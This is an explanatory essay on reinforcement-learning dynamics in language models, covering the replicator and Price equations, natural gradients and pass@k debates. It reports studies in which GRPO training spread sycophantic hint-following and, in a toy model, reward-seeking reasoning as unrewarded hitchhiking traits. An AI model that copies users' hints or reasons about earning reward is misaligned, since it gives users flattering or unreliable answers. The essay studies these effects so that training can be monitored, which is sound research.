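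The extra factor also makes rare successes spread slowly. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1 and another earns 0. If the good action starts at a probability of 0.1% instead of 1%, it takes about 50% longer to reach one half under the replicator equation, but about nine times as long under the ordinary gradient. This calculation assumes that every action's reward is known, so the delay is separate from the difficulty of sampling a rare success.

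### When the extra factor matters

Omidshafiei, Hennes and colleagues proved a result that explains where the ordinary policy gradient and the replicator equation differ. If a developer computes the distribution that a small replicator step would produce and trains the model to imitate it, the first gradient step of that imitation is exactly an ordinary policy-gradient step. Each ordinary update therefore moves the model toward the distribution that selection would produce, but takes only one step before the model is sampled again and a new target is set.

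Filtered imitation shows the same difference. In the example, the target probabilities are 0.25, 0.75 and 0, and the first step toward them changes the logits in proportion to 0.15, 0.45 and −0.6. This is the policy-gradient direction, so the ratio at first shifts toward factoring. If the developer keeps fitting the same target until the model matches it, the ratio returns to 1 to 3. A method that fits each large batch thoroughly, as ReST-EM tries to do, should therefore stay closer to the replicator equation than one that takes a single step on each fresh batch.

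A penalty for moving away from the base model has a similar effect. If a developer maximizes the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, the best policy multiplies each base probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. This is the replicator solution at time 1/β, whatever kind of gradient the developer uses to reach it. In the example, a penalty with β = 1 would leave the model at the probabilities in the exponential reweighting row and keep the two correct methods at 1 to 3, whereas without the penalty that ratio could drift.

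### Natural policy gradient

An ordinary gradient depends on which numbers the developer adjusts. In *A Common Gradient in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kaisers, Bloembergen and Tuyls (2012) compared learning rules for two-player games and found that gradient ascent on the action probabilities differs from the replicator equation only in how it weights each action's update. It gives every action equal weight, while the replicator equation weights each action by its probability. With two actions of probability x and 1 − x, gradient ascent on the probabilities changes x at a rate proportional to the difference in reward. The replicator equation multiplies that rate by x(1 − x), and gradient ascent on the logits multiplies it by x²(1 − x)².

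The natural gradient removes this dependence because it measures the size of a step by how much the probability distribution changes, instead of how much the adjustable numbers change. Raab and colleagues explain the idea with a map. Rome and Chicago have nearly the same latitude, so on a flat grid of latitude and longitude the shortest route from Rome to Chicago runs almost due west. On the globe, the shortest route starts toward the north-west.

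To compute the natural gradient, the developer multiplies the ordinary one by the inverse of the *Fisher information matrix*, which records how strongly small changes in the weights change the distribution. For a tabular softmax policy, the matrix is

$$F = \mathrm{diag}(\pi) - \pi\pi^{\top}$$

The ordinary gradient equals F times the vector of rewards, so multiplying by the inverse of F leaves the rewards. F has no ordinary inverse, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but a generalized inverse ignores that direction. Each logit then grows at a rate equal to its action's reward, which is exponential reweighting. In the example, dividing 0.06, 0.18 and −0.24 by the probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 has the same effect and gives the advantages 0.6, 0.6 and −0.4.

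Barzdukas and colleagues trace this geometry back to Shahshahani's 1979 mathematical framework for genetic linkage and selection. If each type's fitness is constant and distances are measured Shahshahani's way, the replicator equation always moves the population in the direction that raises average fitness fastest.

### From Cross learning to Neural Replicator Dynamics

Economists found the first formal link between reinforcement learning and the replicator equation in a much simpler learner. *Cross learning*, which J. G. Cross proposed in 1973, stores the probability of each action directly. When the player takes an action and receives a reward r between 0 and 1, the rule multiplies every probability by 1 − r, then adds r to the probability of the chosen action. In the example, the probability of substitution has a 10% chance of rising by 0.9, a 30% chance of falling by 0.1 because the player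 factored successfully, and a 60% chance of staying the same. The average change is 0.09 − 0.03 = 0.06, which equals the replicator value.

A single update can be much larger than the average update. One success with a reward of 1 raises the probability of that action to 1, and the player never tries anything else. Börgers and Sarin proved in 1997 that the rule follows the replicator equation in the limit of infinitely small steps. When Bloembergen and colleagues simulated two Cross learners playing each other, they multiplied each update by 0.001, and the learners' paths followed the replicator equation closely.

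Later work extended the link to other learning methods, such as Q-learning, in which the player estimates the value of each action and usually chooses the ones with high estimates. When the player chooses through a softmax, the limiting equation has a replicator term and a mutation-like term that keeps some probability on every action. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) similarly matches the replicator equation with mutation to a softmax update with a bonus for entropy, meaning randomness in the policy. Such a bonus would slow the loss of substitution in the example.

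Omidshafiei, Hennes and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, wanted to combine the replicator equation with neural networks for games in which an opponent keeps changing strategy. If a player has settled on rock and the opponent switches to paper, the player needs to raise the probability of scissors, which is now very low. The ordinary gradient does this much more slowly than the replicator equation because of the extra factor.

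Their method, NeuRD, removes the factor by moving each logit in proportion to the advantage alone. In rock-paper-scissors and simplified forms of poker, it adapted better than the ordinary policy gradient when the rewards changed. It did about as well as a recent baseline on single-player tasks, which were not the paper's main focus.

When NeuRD learns from samples, it has to divide each update by the probability of the sampled action, since otherwise common actions would again receive more updates. A small constant added to the probability keeps the update from becoming too large. This correction would be hard to apply to whole answers from a language model. A 500-token answer whose tokens average a probability of 0.9 has a probability of about 10⁻²³. Dividing by that number would make updates too large to be useful, and any practical constant would be so much larger than the probability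 that every answer would have nearly the same divisor, which would remove the correction. A developer could divide by the probability of each token instead, but rare tokens would still make the updates noisy.

### The best fit for a constrained model

Unlike a table, a neural network cannot represent every distribution over its actions, so the replicator equation may lead to a distribution that no setting of the weights produces. Raab and colleagues proved that the natural gradient then gives the closest possible approximation, for any model whose probabilities are twice differentiable in its weights.

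Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of each rollout's probability grows at a rate equal to the rollout's advantage. For a network, the growth rate is ∇log π(y) multiplied by the rate of change of the weights, so the weights have to satisfy an enormous number of equations at once. The natural gradient chooses the change v that minimizes the average squared error:

$$\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\cdot v - A(y)\big)^2\Big]$$

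This is an ordinary least-squares regression that predicts advantages from the gradients of the log-probabilities. The average weights each rollout by its probability under the policy, so common rollouts count more.

The best fit can still be poor. Suppose the model in the example has one weight that moves the logits of substitution and wrong answers together, and another that moves the logit of factoring. The replicator equation gives relative growth rates of 0.6 for factoring and substitution and −0.4 for wrong answers. Since substitution and wrong answers must have the same rate in this model, the best fit is −0.26 for both and 0.6 for factoring. Substitution therefore becomes less common even though it earns the full reward. Raab and colleagues similarly warn that a model can fit data optimally and still be unsuitable for the problem.

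Raab and colleagues tested their method by moving a two-dimensional bell curve over a surface with many dips, using 40 samples per step. That curve has only five adjustable numbers, whereas a language model with 7 billion weights would have a Fisher matrix with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. They mention newer methods that solve the least-squares problem without inverting the matrix, but language-model developers generally use optimizers that need less computation, such as Adam, which scales each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient.

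### What the theorems assume

| Result | Exact under these conditions |
|---|---|
| Cross learning follows the replicator equation (Börgers and Sarin) | One repeated choice, stored probabilities, rewards from 0 to 1, vanishing steps |
| NeuRD is the Hedge algorithm (Omidshafiei and colleagues) | One repeated choice, a separate logit for each action, known rewards for all actions |
| The natural gradient follows the replicator equation | A separate logit for each action, exact averages, vanishing steps |
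| The natural gradient is the best fit to the replicator equation (Raab and colleagues) | Any smooth model, exact averages, exact Fisher matrix, vanishing steps |
| The more common of two equally good actions pulls ahead (Barzdukas and colleagues) | The ordinary gradient, a separate logit for each action, exact averages, vanishing steps |

The tabular equations assume separate logits. A language model violates this condition most severely because the same weights produce every answer to every prompt, so an update meant for one answer also changes the logits of others.

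Answers are also sequences of tokens, with a softmax at every position. Suppose the substitution and factoring solutions begin with the same words and separate later, while wrong answers differ from them at the first word. Where the two correct methods separate, both continuations earn 1, so the gradient has no difference in reward to act on. If every possible opening had its own table of logits, the exact ordinary gradient would not change the ratio of 1 to 3. If all three answers instead differ from the first word, the earlier calculation applies and factoring pulls ahead. How much the extra factor distorts selection therefore depends on where in the text correct answers separate from wrong ones.

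For language models, the averages also have to be estimated from samples. Soubki and colleagues could calculate them exactly only for a toy policy with 512 prompts and 16 actions per prompt. In the example, about 43% of groups of eight rollouts would contain no substitution, compared with 6% that contain no factoring. A group without substitution leaves substitution's logit unchanged, while factoring's logit may rise. On average the sampled updates still match the ordinary gradient, but a single run can drift far from it.

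Developers also take finite steps. For one prompt, with small steps and exact averages, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the speed of learning but not the path. Across many prompts, it also changes the path because it weights the prompts unequally.

Despite these departures, a selection equation can describe a network well if its behavior divides into a few recognizable types. Barzdukas and colleagues created such a network by fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on answers from two invented characters. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. The fine-tuned model took each role about half the time. They then trained it with GRPO on questions labeled A, rewarding only correct answers.

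The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labeled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labeled B, although the questions were otherwise identical. In a 27-billion-weight version of Gemma, accuracy likewise rose from 46% to 92% on one label and fell from 44% to zero on the other. The researchers had deliberately trained the two characters into the model, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary models divide so neatly. It also can't distinguish the replicator equation from the ordinary gradient, because both predict that Alice will take over when Bob gets no reward. Testing the extra factor would require two characters who get the same reward but start at different frequencies.

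## What does the Price equation reveal about traits that change in training?

The replicator equation tracks how common each answer becomes, but developers often care about a property that many answers share, such as length, politeness or a habit of agreeing with the user. In 1970 George Price published an equation that splits the change in a population's average for any such property into two parts, one due to some individuals becoming more common than others and one due to the individuals themselves changing. Biologists have since used it to study social behavior, the virulence of pathogens and the loss of species from ecosystems. In November 2026 Soubki and colleagues applied it to language models trained with GRPO.

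The Price equation holds for any rule that changes probabilities, including the ordinary policy gradient and the replicator equation, so a good fit doesn't show which rule produced the change.

### Deriving the equation

Treat each possible pair of a prompt x and an output a as one individual. Let P(x, a) be the probability of the pair before an update and P′(x, a) its probability afterwards. The pair's fitness is the ratio

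$$\omega(x,a) = \frac{P'(x,a)}{P(x,a)}$$

A text that becomes twice as likely has a fitness of 2. Average fitness ω under the old probabilities is 1, because the new probabilities sum to one. This holds only if the update gives no probability to pairs that had none before. A language model meets this condition because its softmax gives every text a nonzero probability.

Now let s(x, a) be a score for some trait, s′ the score of the same pair after the update, and T the average score. The new average is the sum of P′s′ over all pairs, which equals the old-probability average of ωs′. Writing s′ as s + Δs gives

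$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s] + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]}_{\text{transmission}}$$

The last step holds because ω averages 1, so 𝔼[ωs] − 𝔼[s] is the covariance of ω and s. This selection term is positive when the pairs that gained probability had above-average scores. The transmission term is the average change in the pairs' own scores, weighted by their new probabilities.

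In animal breeding the transmission term can be large. In the earlier example, parents from the top quarter of a herd were 1.27 standard deviations above the average, but their offspring were only 0.38 above it. The selection term is therefore 1.27 and the transmission term is −0.89.

For a trait that depends only on the text, the transmission term is zero. An answer that flatters the user does so whichever version of the model wrote it, so Δs is zero for every pair. This follows from our choice to treat texts as the individuals, not from how training works. If we counted the eight scored rollouts as parents and the next round's rollouts as their offspring, anything the model failed to learn from the winners would appear as negative transmission, as it does in the herd. When the individuals are texts, the same shortfall appears as values of ω closer to 1.

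### A worked example

Suppose the model solves an algebra problem by substitution 10% of the time and by factoring 30% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 60%. Every factoring solution begins with the word "Clearly", and so do a third of the wrong answers, but no substitution solution does. Half of all answers therefore begin this way. The checker scores only the final result.

| | Substitution | Factoring | Wrong answer |
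|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the update | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Share beginning with "Clearly" | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Fitness under exponential reweighting | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0.59 |
| Fitness under one ordinary gradient step | 1.13 | 1.28 | 0.84 |

Under exponential reweighting, the average of ωs is 0.3 × 1.61 + 0.2 × 0.59, or about 0.60. Subtracting the original 0.5 gives a covariance of 0.10, so the share of answers beginning with "Clearly" rises from 50% to 60%. Under the ordinary gradient step, the average is about 0.55, so the share rises to 55%. The share rises in both cases, although the word itself is not rewarded, because the word is more common among correct answers (three in four) than among wrong ones (one in three).

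### Traits that spread without a reward for them

Soubki and colleagues call this *trait hitchhiking*, by analogy with how selection on one trait changes others. For example, Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone in 1959, and within a few generations some had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Soubki and colleagues define a hitchhiker as a trait that the reward does not explicitly target but whose average covariance with ω over a stretch of training is nonzero. Covariances are almost never exactly zero, so nearly every untargeted trait qualifies, and the size of the effect is more useful to know.

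The researchers first simulated training with a table of probabilities in place of a neural network. Each of 512 prompts had 16 possible actions, and each action had a hidden quality that set its chance of earning a reward. Some actions also had a trait that did not influence the reward. The researchers controlled how strongly this trait correlated with quality and how common it was at the start. They then ran 2,000 GRPO updates, each on 64 prompts with eight sampled actions per prompt.

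The trait became more common when it was associated with high quality and less common when it was associated with low quality, although the rewards were the same in every version. A trait that no action had could not appear. The running total of the selection terms matched the trait's path exactly, as it must when the program can list every action. When the researchers estimated the terms from samples instead, the final total was within 0.0052 of the true change with 64 or more samples per update, but off by up to 0.024 with fewer.

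The second experiment used a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has about half a billion weights. The model answered four-option arithmetic questions, such as (36 + 22) × 6, with a single letter. Soubki and colleagues added a hint from the user to each prompt, such as "My guess is B," and trained separate sets of models with hints that were correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. They trained another set without hints. The reward was 1 for the correct letter and 0 otherwise, regardless of the hint. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers per question, and the researchers ran each version three times.

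To measure the hints' influence on the model, they wrote 512 test questions and gave each one two different wrong hints. They then compared how often the model chose a wrong option when the hint suggested it with how often it chose that same option when the hint suggested a different wrong one. The difference is 0 for a model that ignores hints and 1 for a model that always copies them. This measures *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with the user, better than counting agreements does, because a model that is bad at arithmetic will sometimes choose the hinted option by chance.

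Models trained with hints that were correct at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the test. The test hints were worded differently from the training hints, so the models had not just memorized certain phrases. The measure stayed near zero for models trained with no hints or with hints that were correct 10% or 25% of the time. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so copying hints that are right half the time doubles a guesser's score. When hints are right only 10% of the time, avoiding the hinted option would raise a guesser's score to 30%. A model that did this consistently would score about −0.33 on the measure, so the models trained with 10% hints did not learn to do it.

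The researchers also estimated the selection term at every update. They sampled answers from the model before the update, then calculated how likely the updated model was to write exactly the same text. Averaged over the three runs, the sum of these estimates over 100 updates differed from the directly measured change by less than 0.033 in every version of the experiment.

Hint-following is a different kind of hitchhiker from the trait in the simulation, which had no effect on the reward. Copying a correct hint earned the reward, so the reward favored copying even though the reward rule did not mention hints. A longer sentence or a favorite word may spread only because good answers happen to contain it, whereas a shortcut spreads because it earns reward. The covariance is positive in both cases, so it does not distinguish them. Changing the accuracy of the hints does, and this part of the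 experiment would have been just as informative without the Price equation.

### When the trait is inside the model

Some traits are not visible in the text. Researchers can measure them with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Soubki and colleagues applied one with 32,768 features to layer 12 of 24 in Qwen3.5-2B-Base. For each feature, they scored an answer by the feature's highest activation anywhere in it.

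They then trained the model with GRPO on the GSM8K word problems for 20 updates, with rewards that depended only on whether the final number was correct. Before training, they measured how each feature correlated with correct answers. They chose the five features with the strongest positive correlations (about 0.25 to 0.27), the five with the strongest negative correlations (about −0.37 to −0.40), and five with correlations near zero as controls.

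An internal trait can have a non-zero transmission term, because an update can change how the model represents a text it has written. To rule this out in the main experiment, the researchers trained only the layers above layer 12. Each text then produced the same activity at layer 12 throughout training, so only the selection term remained.

Features initially associated with correct answers generally became more active, while those associated with wrong answers generally became less active. Both groups leveled off after three to five updates, but the share of correct answers in training kept rising, from about 16% to 63% over the run. The selection term closely matched the separately measured change at each update, with a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02 across the ten non-control features.

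The researchers also trained all 24 layers, so that the transmission term could differ from zero. For the five features that had been associated with correct answers, the transmission term was on average 55% as large as the observed change. For the five associated with wrong answers, it was 2% as large, and selection explained nearly all of the change.

One feature shows why the split can be useful. Its average activation fell by about 0.05 over the first three updates in all three runs, even though answers with this feature were becoming more common. The selection term was about +0.10, but the transmission term was about −0.15 because the changed layers responded less strongly to the same text. A developer who tracked only the average might wrongly conclude that training was making such answers rarer. Soubki and colleagues checked the two terms with new samples from both versions of the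 model and found the same opposing signs in every run.

These estimates become unreliable when the model changes a lot between measurements. The researchers weight each sampled answer by its ω, and after a large change a few answers have very high weights while the rest have almost none. Between consecutive updates in the main experiment, 512 answers gave as much information as 369 to 485 equally weighted ones. Over the first three updates of the all-layer experiment, they gave only as much as 6 to 12. Longer texts are likely to make the problem worse, because ω is the product of one ratio per token. Answers in these experiments had at most 16 tokens in the hint task and 256 on GSM8K, far fewer than an agent produces in a long task.

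### One equation for evolution, inference and optimization

The equation also applies outside reinforcement learning, for example to Bayesian inference. When new evidence arrives, a person multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by ω, which is how well that hypothesis predicted the evidence divided by the average over all the hypotheses. Hypotheses that predict well gain probability, just as types with high fitness gain members. A doctor who revises the probabilities of several diagnoses after a blood test could therefore use the Price equation to calculate the change in the patient's expected length of illness.

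Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends this to most common learning algorithms. The law is

$$\Delta\theta = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\xi}$$

Here θ is a list of parameters, which biologists would call traits. The *force* f is the slope of performance with respect to each parameter. The *metric* M rescales the step, usually to account for curvature. The *bias* b covers changes that do not come directly from the force, such as momentum carried over from earlier steps. The last term, ξ, is random noise with an average of zero.

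Frank starts from the Price equation and fits a straight line that predicts fitness from the parameter. The covariance of fitness and the parameter equals the slope of the line times the parameter's variance. With many parameters, the slopes form the vector f and the variances and covariances form the matrix M, so the selection term becomes Mf. The transmission term becomes the bias, and Frank adds the noise separately.

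In natural selection, M contains the variation in a population, so a species changes slowly in traits that vary little. Newton's method, a standard optimization technique, gets M from the curvature of the function it optimizes. Plain gradient descent uses the same constant for every weight, while Adam uses a separate scale for each weight and adds momentum. Frank also shows that as a population shrinks toward a single point, the fitted slopes become ordinary gradients, so the law covers updates to a single set of weights.

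Frank treats possible parameter settings as the population in the Price equation, while Soubki and colleagues use possible texts. The same training run therefore fits the equation in two ways. Frank also writes that the law "is not an empirical hypothesis" and describes it as a way of writing down change that is valuable for the connections it brings out.

### What a close fit can show

The fact that the Price equation holds in training is not evidence that training resembles evolution, because its derivation assumes nothing about rewards, competition or inheritance. It uses only the definition of an average and the rule that probabilities sum to one. If a developer added small random numbers to a model's weights, the covariance of ω with any fixed trait would still equal the change in the trait's average. The same would be true if the change came from a penalty for diverging from the base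 model, or from an update on a different prompt that affected this one through shared weights. The equation also holds for both gradient steps in the worked example, although only exponential reweighting follows the replicator equation.

The close match in the experiments therefore tests the measurements. For a trait fixed by the text, the estimated and observed changes can differ only because of sampling error or a mistake in the calculations. A correlation of 0.98 shows that 512 samples per update were enough to estimate the covariance in that setting, but it doesn't show why the model changed.

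The researchers also can't do the calculation in advance. They need the updated model to find ω, because ω depends on how likely that model is to produce a text that the earlier model wrote. Someone who has the updated model could sample from it and measure the trait directly.

Soubki and colleagues accept this. They describe the equation as a way of accounting for how much of a change comes from selection and how much from transmission, and say that forecasting would require a *closure*, an added assumption that determines future values of ω and the trait from what is known now. They still think the accounting is useful for safety, because it shows how training on a correctly specified reward can spread other traits. They recommend tracking unwanted traits throughout training, not only at the end. They also suggest lowering the reward for any answer that shows an unwanted trait, although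 they have not tested this, and it could work only as well as the trait's detector.

When a trait is internal, the Price equation can separate two causes of change that direct sampling can't distinguish. Sampling from the model before and after training shows that a feature's average fell. Scoring the same texts with both versions shows whether the model writes different texts or represents the same texts differently. If it represents them differently, a detector that relies on the model's internal activity may be becoming less reliable.

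### From accounting to prediction

The replicator equation offers a simple closure. For a small step of size η, it sets ω to about 1 + η(r − r̄), where r is the reward and r̄ the average reward. Putting this into the selection term gives

$$\Delta T \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r, s)$$

This formula uses only the current model's answers, their rewards and their trait scores, so a developer can calculate it before the update. With many prompts, the advantage on each prompt replaces r − r̄. In the worked example, the covariance of reward with "Clearly" is 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10. For a step size of 1, the formula predicts a rise of 10 percentage points, and exponential reweighting produces 10.2.

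Unlike the Price equation, this prediction can fail. Under exponential reweighting, the share of answers beginning with "Clearly" rises by 0.42 percentage points for each percentage point gained in the success rate. Under the ordinary gradient step, it rises by 0.53. This is because the gradient step favors factoring over the equally correct substitution, and the factoring solutions all contain the word. Measuring this ratio for several traits could therefore show whether a real training run is closer to the replicator equation or the ordinary gradient.

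The feature experiment comes closest to such a test. The researchers measured each feature's correlation with correct answers once, before training, and its sign generally matched the direction the feature later moved. This predictive evidence is limited because they chose the ten features for their extreme correlations, and the initial correlation did not determine how far a feature moved or when it stopped. The features leveled off within five updates even though the model was still learning, so a correlation measured at the start predicts little about the rest of a run.

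A developer can also use the split to control training. *PRICE-RL*, a 2026 algorithm for designing biological sequences such as proteins, divides each update into selection, which reweights variants the policy already supports, and transmission, which moves the policy into new regions of sequence space. Soubki and colleagues define the terms differently and would count both parts as selection when every text has some probability. *PRICE-RL*'s controller adjusts the balance between the two parts toward a target that depends on how quickly the reward changes as one moves away from a given sequence.

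In all 1,600 checks, the algorithm's two parts add up to the full update within computer precision. The algebra guarantees this, so the results on search problems are more informative. On a dataset of 149,361 variants of a protein called GB1, the algorithm did about as well as AdaLead, an existing search method, when each could test 500 variants, and 12.4% better when each could test 8,000. It also found 2.5 times as many different variants in the top 1% at the same level of fitness. When the true reward was replaced with a deliberately poor stand-in, an alarm based on the balance between selection and transmission went off an average of 18.6 rounds before a simpler one based on the variance of the reward. The extension to language-model policies has less support, because the only reported result is that the two parts still add up.

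In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. They report that it held up in tests on several reinforcement-learning pipelines. They aim to replace the mostly qualitative arguments about why traits spread with measurements that researchers can compare, and to find interventions that address the cause of a misaligned trait.

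*Physics of RL* presents an earlier toy model of one possible pressure, the diversity of training. It hypothesizes that more diverse training makes a model more likely to start reasoning about how to earn reward. In the toy model, reward-seeking reasoning can dominate after training even if it is very rare at the start, if the training is diverse enough. When starting probability and diversity are both plotted on logarithmic scales, a roughly straight line separates the cases where this reasoning dominates from those where it doesn't. A developer could test a relationship like this by choosing the mix of training environments in advance and checking which strategy dominates.

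## Where does the variation come from, and can training go beyond it?

Selection changes how common variants are, but it doesn't supply them. Biologists distinguish two sources of variants. *Standing variation* is already present in a population when selection begins. Marine sticklebacks, for example, carry at low frequency a gene variant that reduces the bony plates on their sides, and it repeatedly became common as sticklebacks settled in freshwater lakes. *New mutation* produces variants that did not exist before. In 1988 Richard Lenski began growing twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in a medium containing citrate, which the species normally cannot eat when oxygen is present. One population evolved the ability to do so after about 31,000 generations, and selection could not favor that ability until mutation had produced it.

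For a language model, standing variation is the set of behaviors that the base model already produces with some probability. Training can reinforce a behavior directly only if the model samples it, because the update is an average over sampled rollouts. A behavior that is never sampled may still become more or less likely, because the same weights produce every answer, but no reward for that behavior guides the change.

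A softmax gives every possible text a probability above zero, so a language model has no exact counterpart to a gene variant that doesn't exist yet. *On the Limits of RLVR* presents a proof that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (rewards that a program can check) mostly preserves the base model's *support*, the set of outputs it can produce. This limit matters in practice only if "support" means the outputs likely enough to appear in a realistic number of samples.

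### How often a rare behavior appears

A behavior with probability p appears at least once in n rollouts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Probability per rollout | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 256 rollouts | 1,024 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 47% | 92% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 6.2% | 23% | 64% |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 0.64% | 2.5% | 9.7% |

If a behavior has a probability of 0.001 per rollout, the developer needs about 690 rollouts for an even chance of seeing it once. Returning to the same prompt 100 times, with 16 rollouts each time, gives an 80% chance if the probability doesn't change in the meantime. A habit that can occur on any prompt is much easier to find than the answer to one problem. In a batch of 128 prompts with eight rollouts each, a habit with a probability of 0.001 on every prompt has a 64% chance of appearing at least once.

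When only one rollout in a group of G succeeds, GRPO gives it a large advantage of √(G − 1), which is about 3.9 in a group of 16 and 7.9 in a group of 64. The model still learns nothing from a group with no successes.

Larger groups of rollouts per prompt are not always the best way to find rare successes. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) compared groups of five and 64 rollouts when training a language model with 1 billion weights. One training set contained only school mathematics problems that the base model had solved at most eight times in 64 attempts. Both group sizes usually reached similar final accuracy, but the small groups improved faster per unit of compute early in training. Smaller groups leave more compute for other prompts, where a success may be easier to find.

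### Giving the base model many attempts

If reinforcement learning only makes a base model's existing behaviors more common, the base model should solve everything the trained model solves, given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing the pass@k of open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The mathematics models had 7 to 32 billion weights.

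The trained models were more accurate with one attempt. The base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark, with similar results on the other tasks. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

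An example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves every problem in a set 5% of the time, and training raises the success rate to 80% on half of the problems but lowers it to 0.1% on the other half. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 40%. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model solves nearly every problem at least once, while the trained model solves about 56%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the range of problems it can solve has shrunk. The next section discusses how training loses variation and makes some answers rarer.

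Yue and colleagues also sampled 16 answers from each model to two problems from the AIME contest and calculated the *perplexity* of each answer under the base model. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, averaged per token. The trained model's answers fell in the range of the base model's more probable answers, and Yue and colleagues concluded that training had not introduced new reasoning.

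A sample of two problems is small, and a per-token average can hide a few unlikely but decisive choices. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, of which 990 are almost certain and ten have a probability of 1% each. Its perplexity is about 1.05, close to the minimum of 1, but the chance of sampling that exact text is about 10⁻²⁰. Low perplexity therefore shows that a text's tokens are likely on average under the base model, but the model might still never write that text.

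Yue and colleagues found that one method, distillation from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, did raise the whole pass@k curve. The biological counterpart is gene flow, in which migrants bring in variants that the local population lacks.

In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argued the opposite, that prolonged reinforcement learning can let a model solve some problems that the base model misses even after extensive sampling. They suggested that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and had often stayed within a single domain such as mathematics. Yue and colleagues found that pass@256 fell during training, which counts against the idea that more steps are enough, though their run used only one domain.

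### Why pass@k at large k is contested

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k answers passes the checker, so the chance of solving a problem by luck grows with k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random each time would have a pass@256 of 23% and a pass@1024 of 64%. A language model that can rule out most of the numbers would do better, even if its reasoning were wrong.

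Yue and colleagues knew of this problem and read some of the reasoning themselves. On GSM8K, they checked the problems that each model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, where guessing is a greater risk, the base model produced sound solutions for five of six problems, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six. The base model therefore reached some of its rare successes through sound reasoning, but these checks cover few of the problems that matter at large k.

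Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, with another language model judging the reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on 17,000 mathematics problems. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under the stricter measure, the trained model kept a clear lead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every k up to 1,024.

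The lead was largest on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the base model could not have memorized them. The lead was smaller on easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes physics problems and answers that are not whole numbers. The result also depends on the judge, although Wen and colleagues inspected doubtful cases by hand and agreed that the errors it had found were real.

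Programming tasks are a useful check because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing as in mathematics. Wen and colleagues, who used different models, found that a 7-billion-weight model trained by reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its starting model on most versions of the benchmark LiveCodeBench, with up to 1,024 attempts. Guessing therefore can't explain the whole disagreement, and the training recipe probably matters too.

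A model that fails a problem k times may also still be able to solve it. A model with a 1% success rate on a problem fails all of 64 attempts about 53% of the time, so two evaluations of the same model would differ on which hard problems it can solve. A larger k reduces this error but increases the number of lucky guesses, and with a large enough k even random tokens would form a correct solution.

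The choice of k should depend on what the measure is for. Pass@1 matters to a person who wants one answer, while pass@100 may matter to someone with a reliable checker. For judging whether training could have found a behavior by sampling, the relevant k is the number of rollouts in the training run on prompts where that behavior could earn a reward.

### Small changes to what the base model does

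Some of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from changes that have little to do with reasoning. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They trained one sparse autoencoder on internal activity from the base model and from later stages of the same GRPO run, so each feature meant the same thing throughout and they could track its average activation over time.

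Most of the change was concentrated in about ten features. Those that grew stronger marked arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and breaks between steps, while those that weakened included features for the objects and units in a problem. Du and colleagues then added the strengthened features to the base model's activity without any reinforcement learning. When answers had to be both correct and in the right format, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the trained model's 17.5%. When format was ignored, accuracy rose only from 27.5% to 33.3%. Most of this early gain therefore came from putting answers in the required format.

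Longer training had a larger effect. After 2,000 more steps, the trained model scored 40.8% when format did not count, compared with 30.0% for the base model. This supports the suggestion in *ProRL* that short runs miss some of the effect, but it doesn't show that the base model could not have produced the additional answers.

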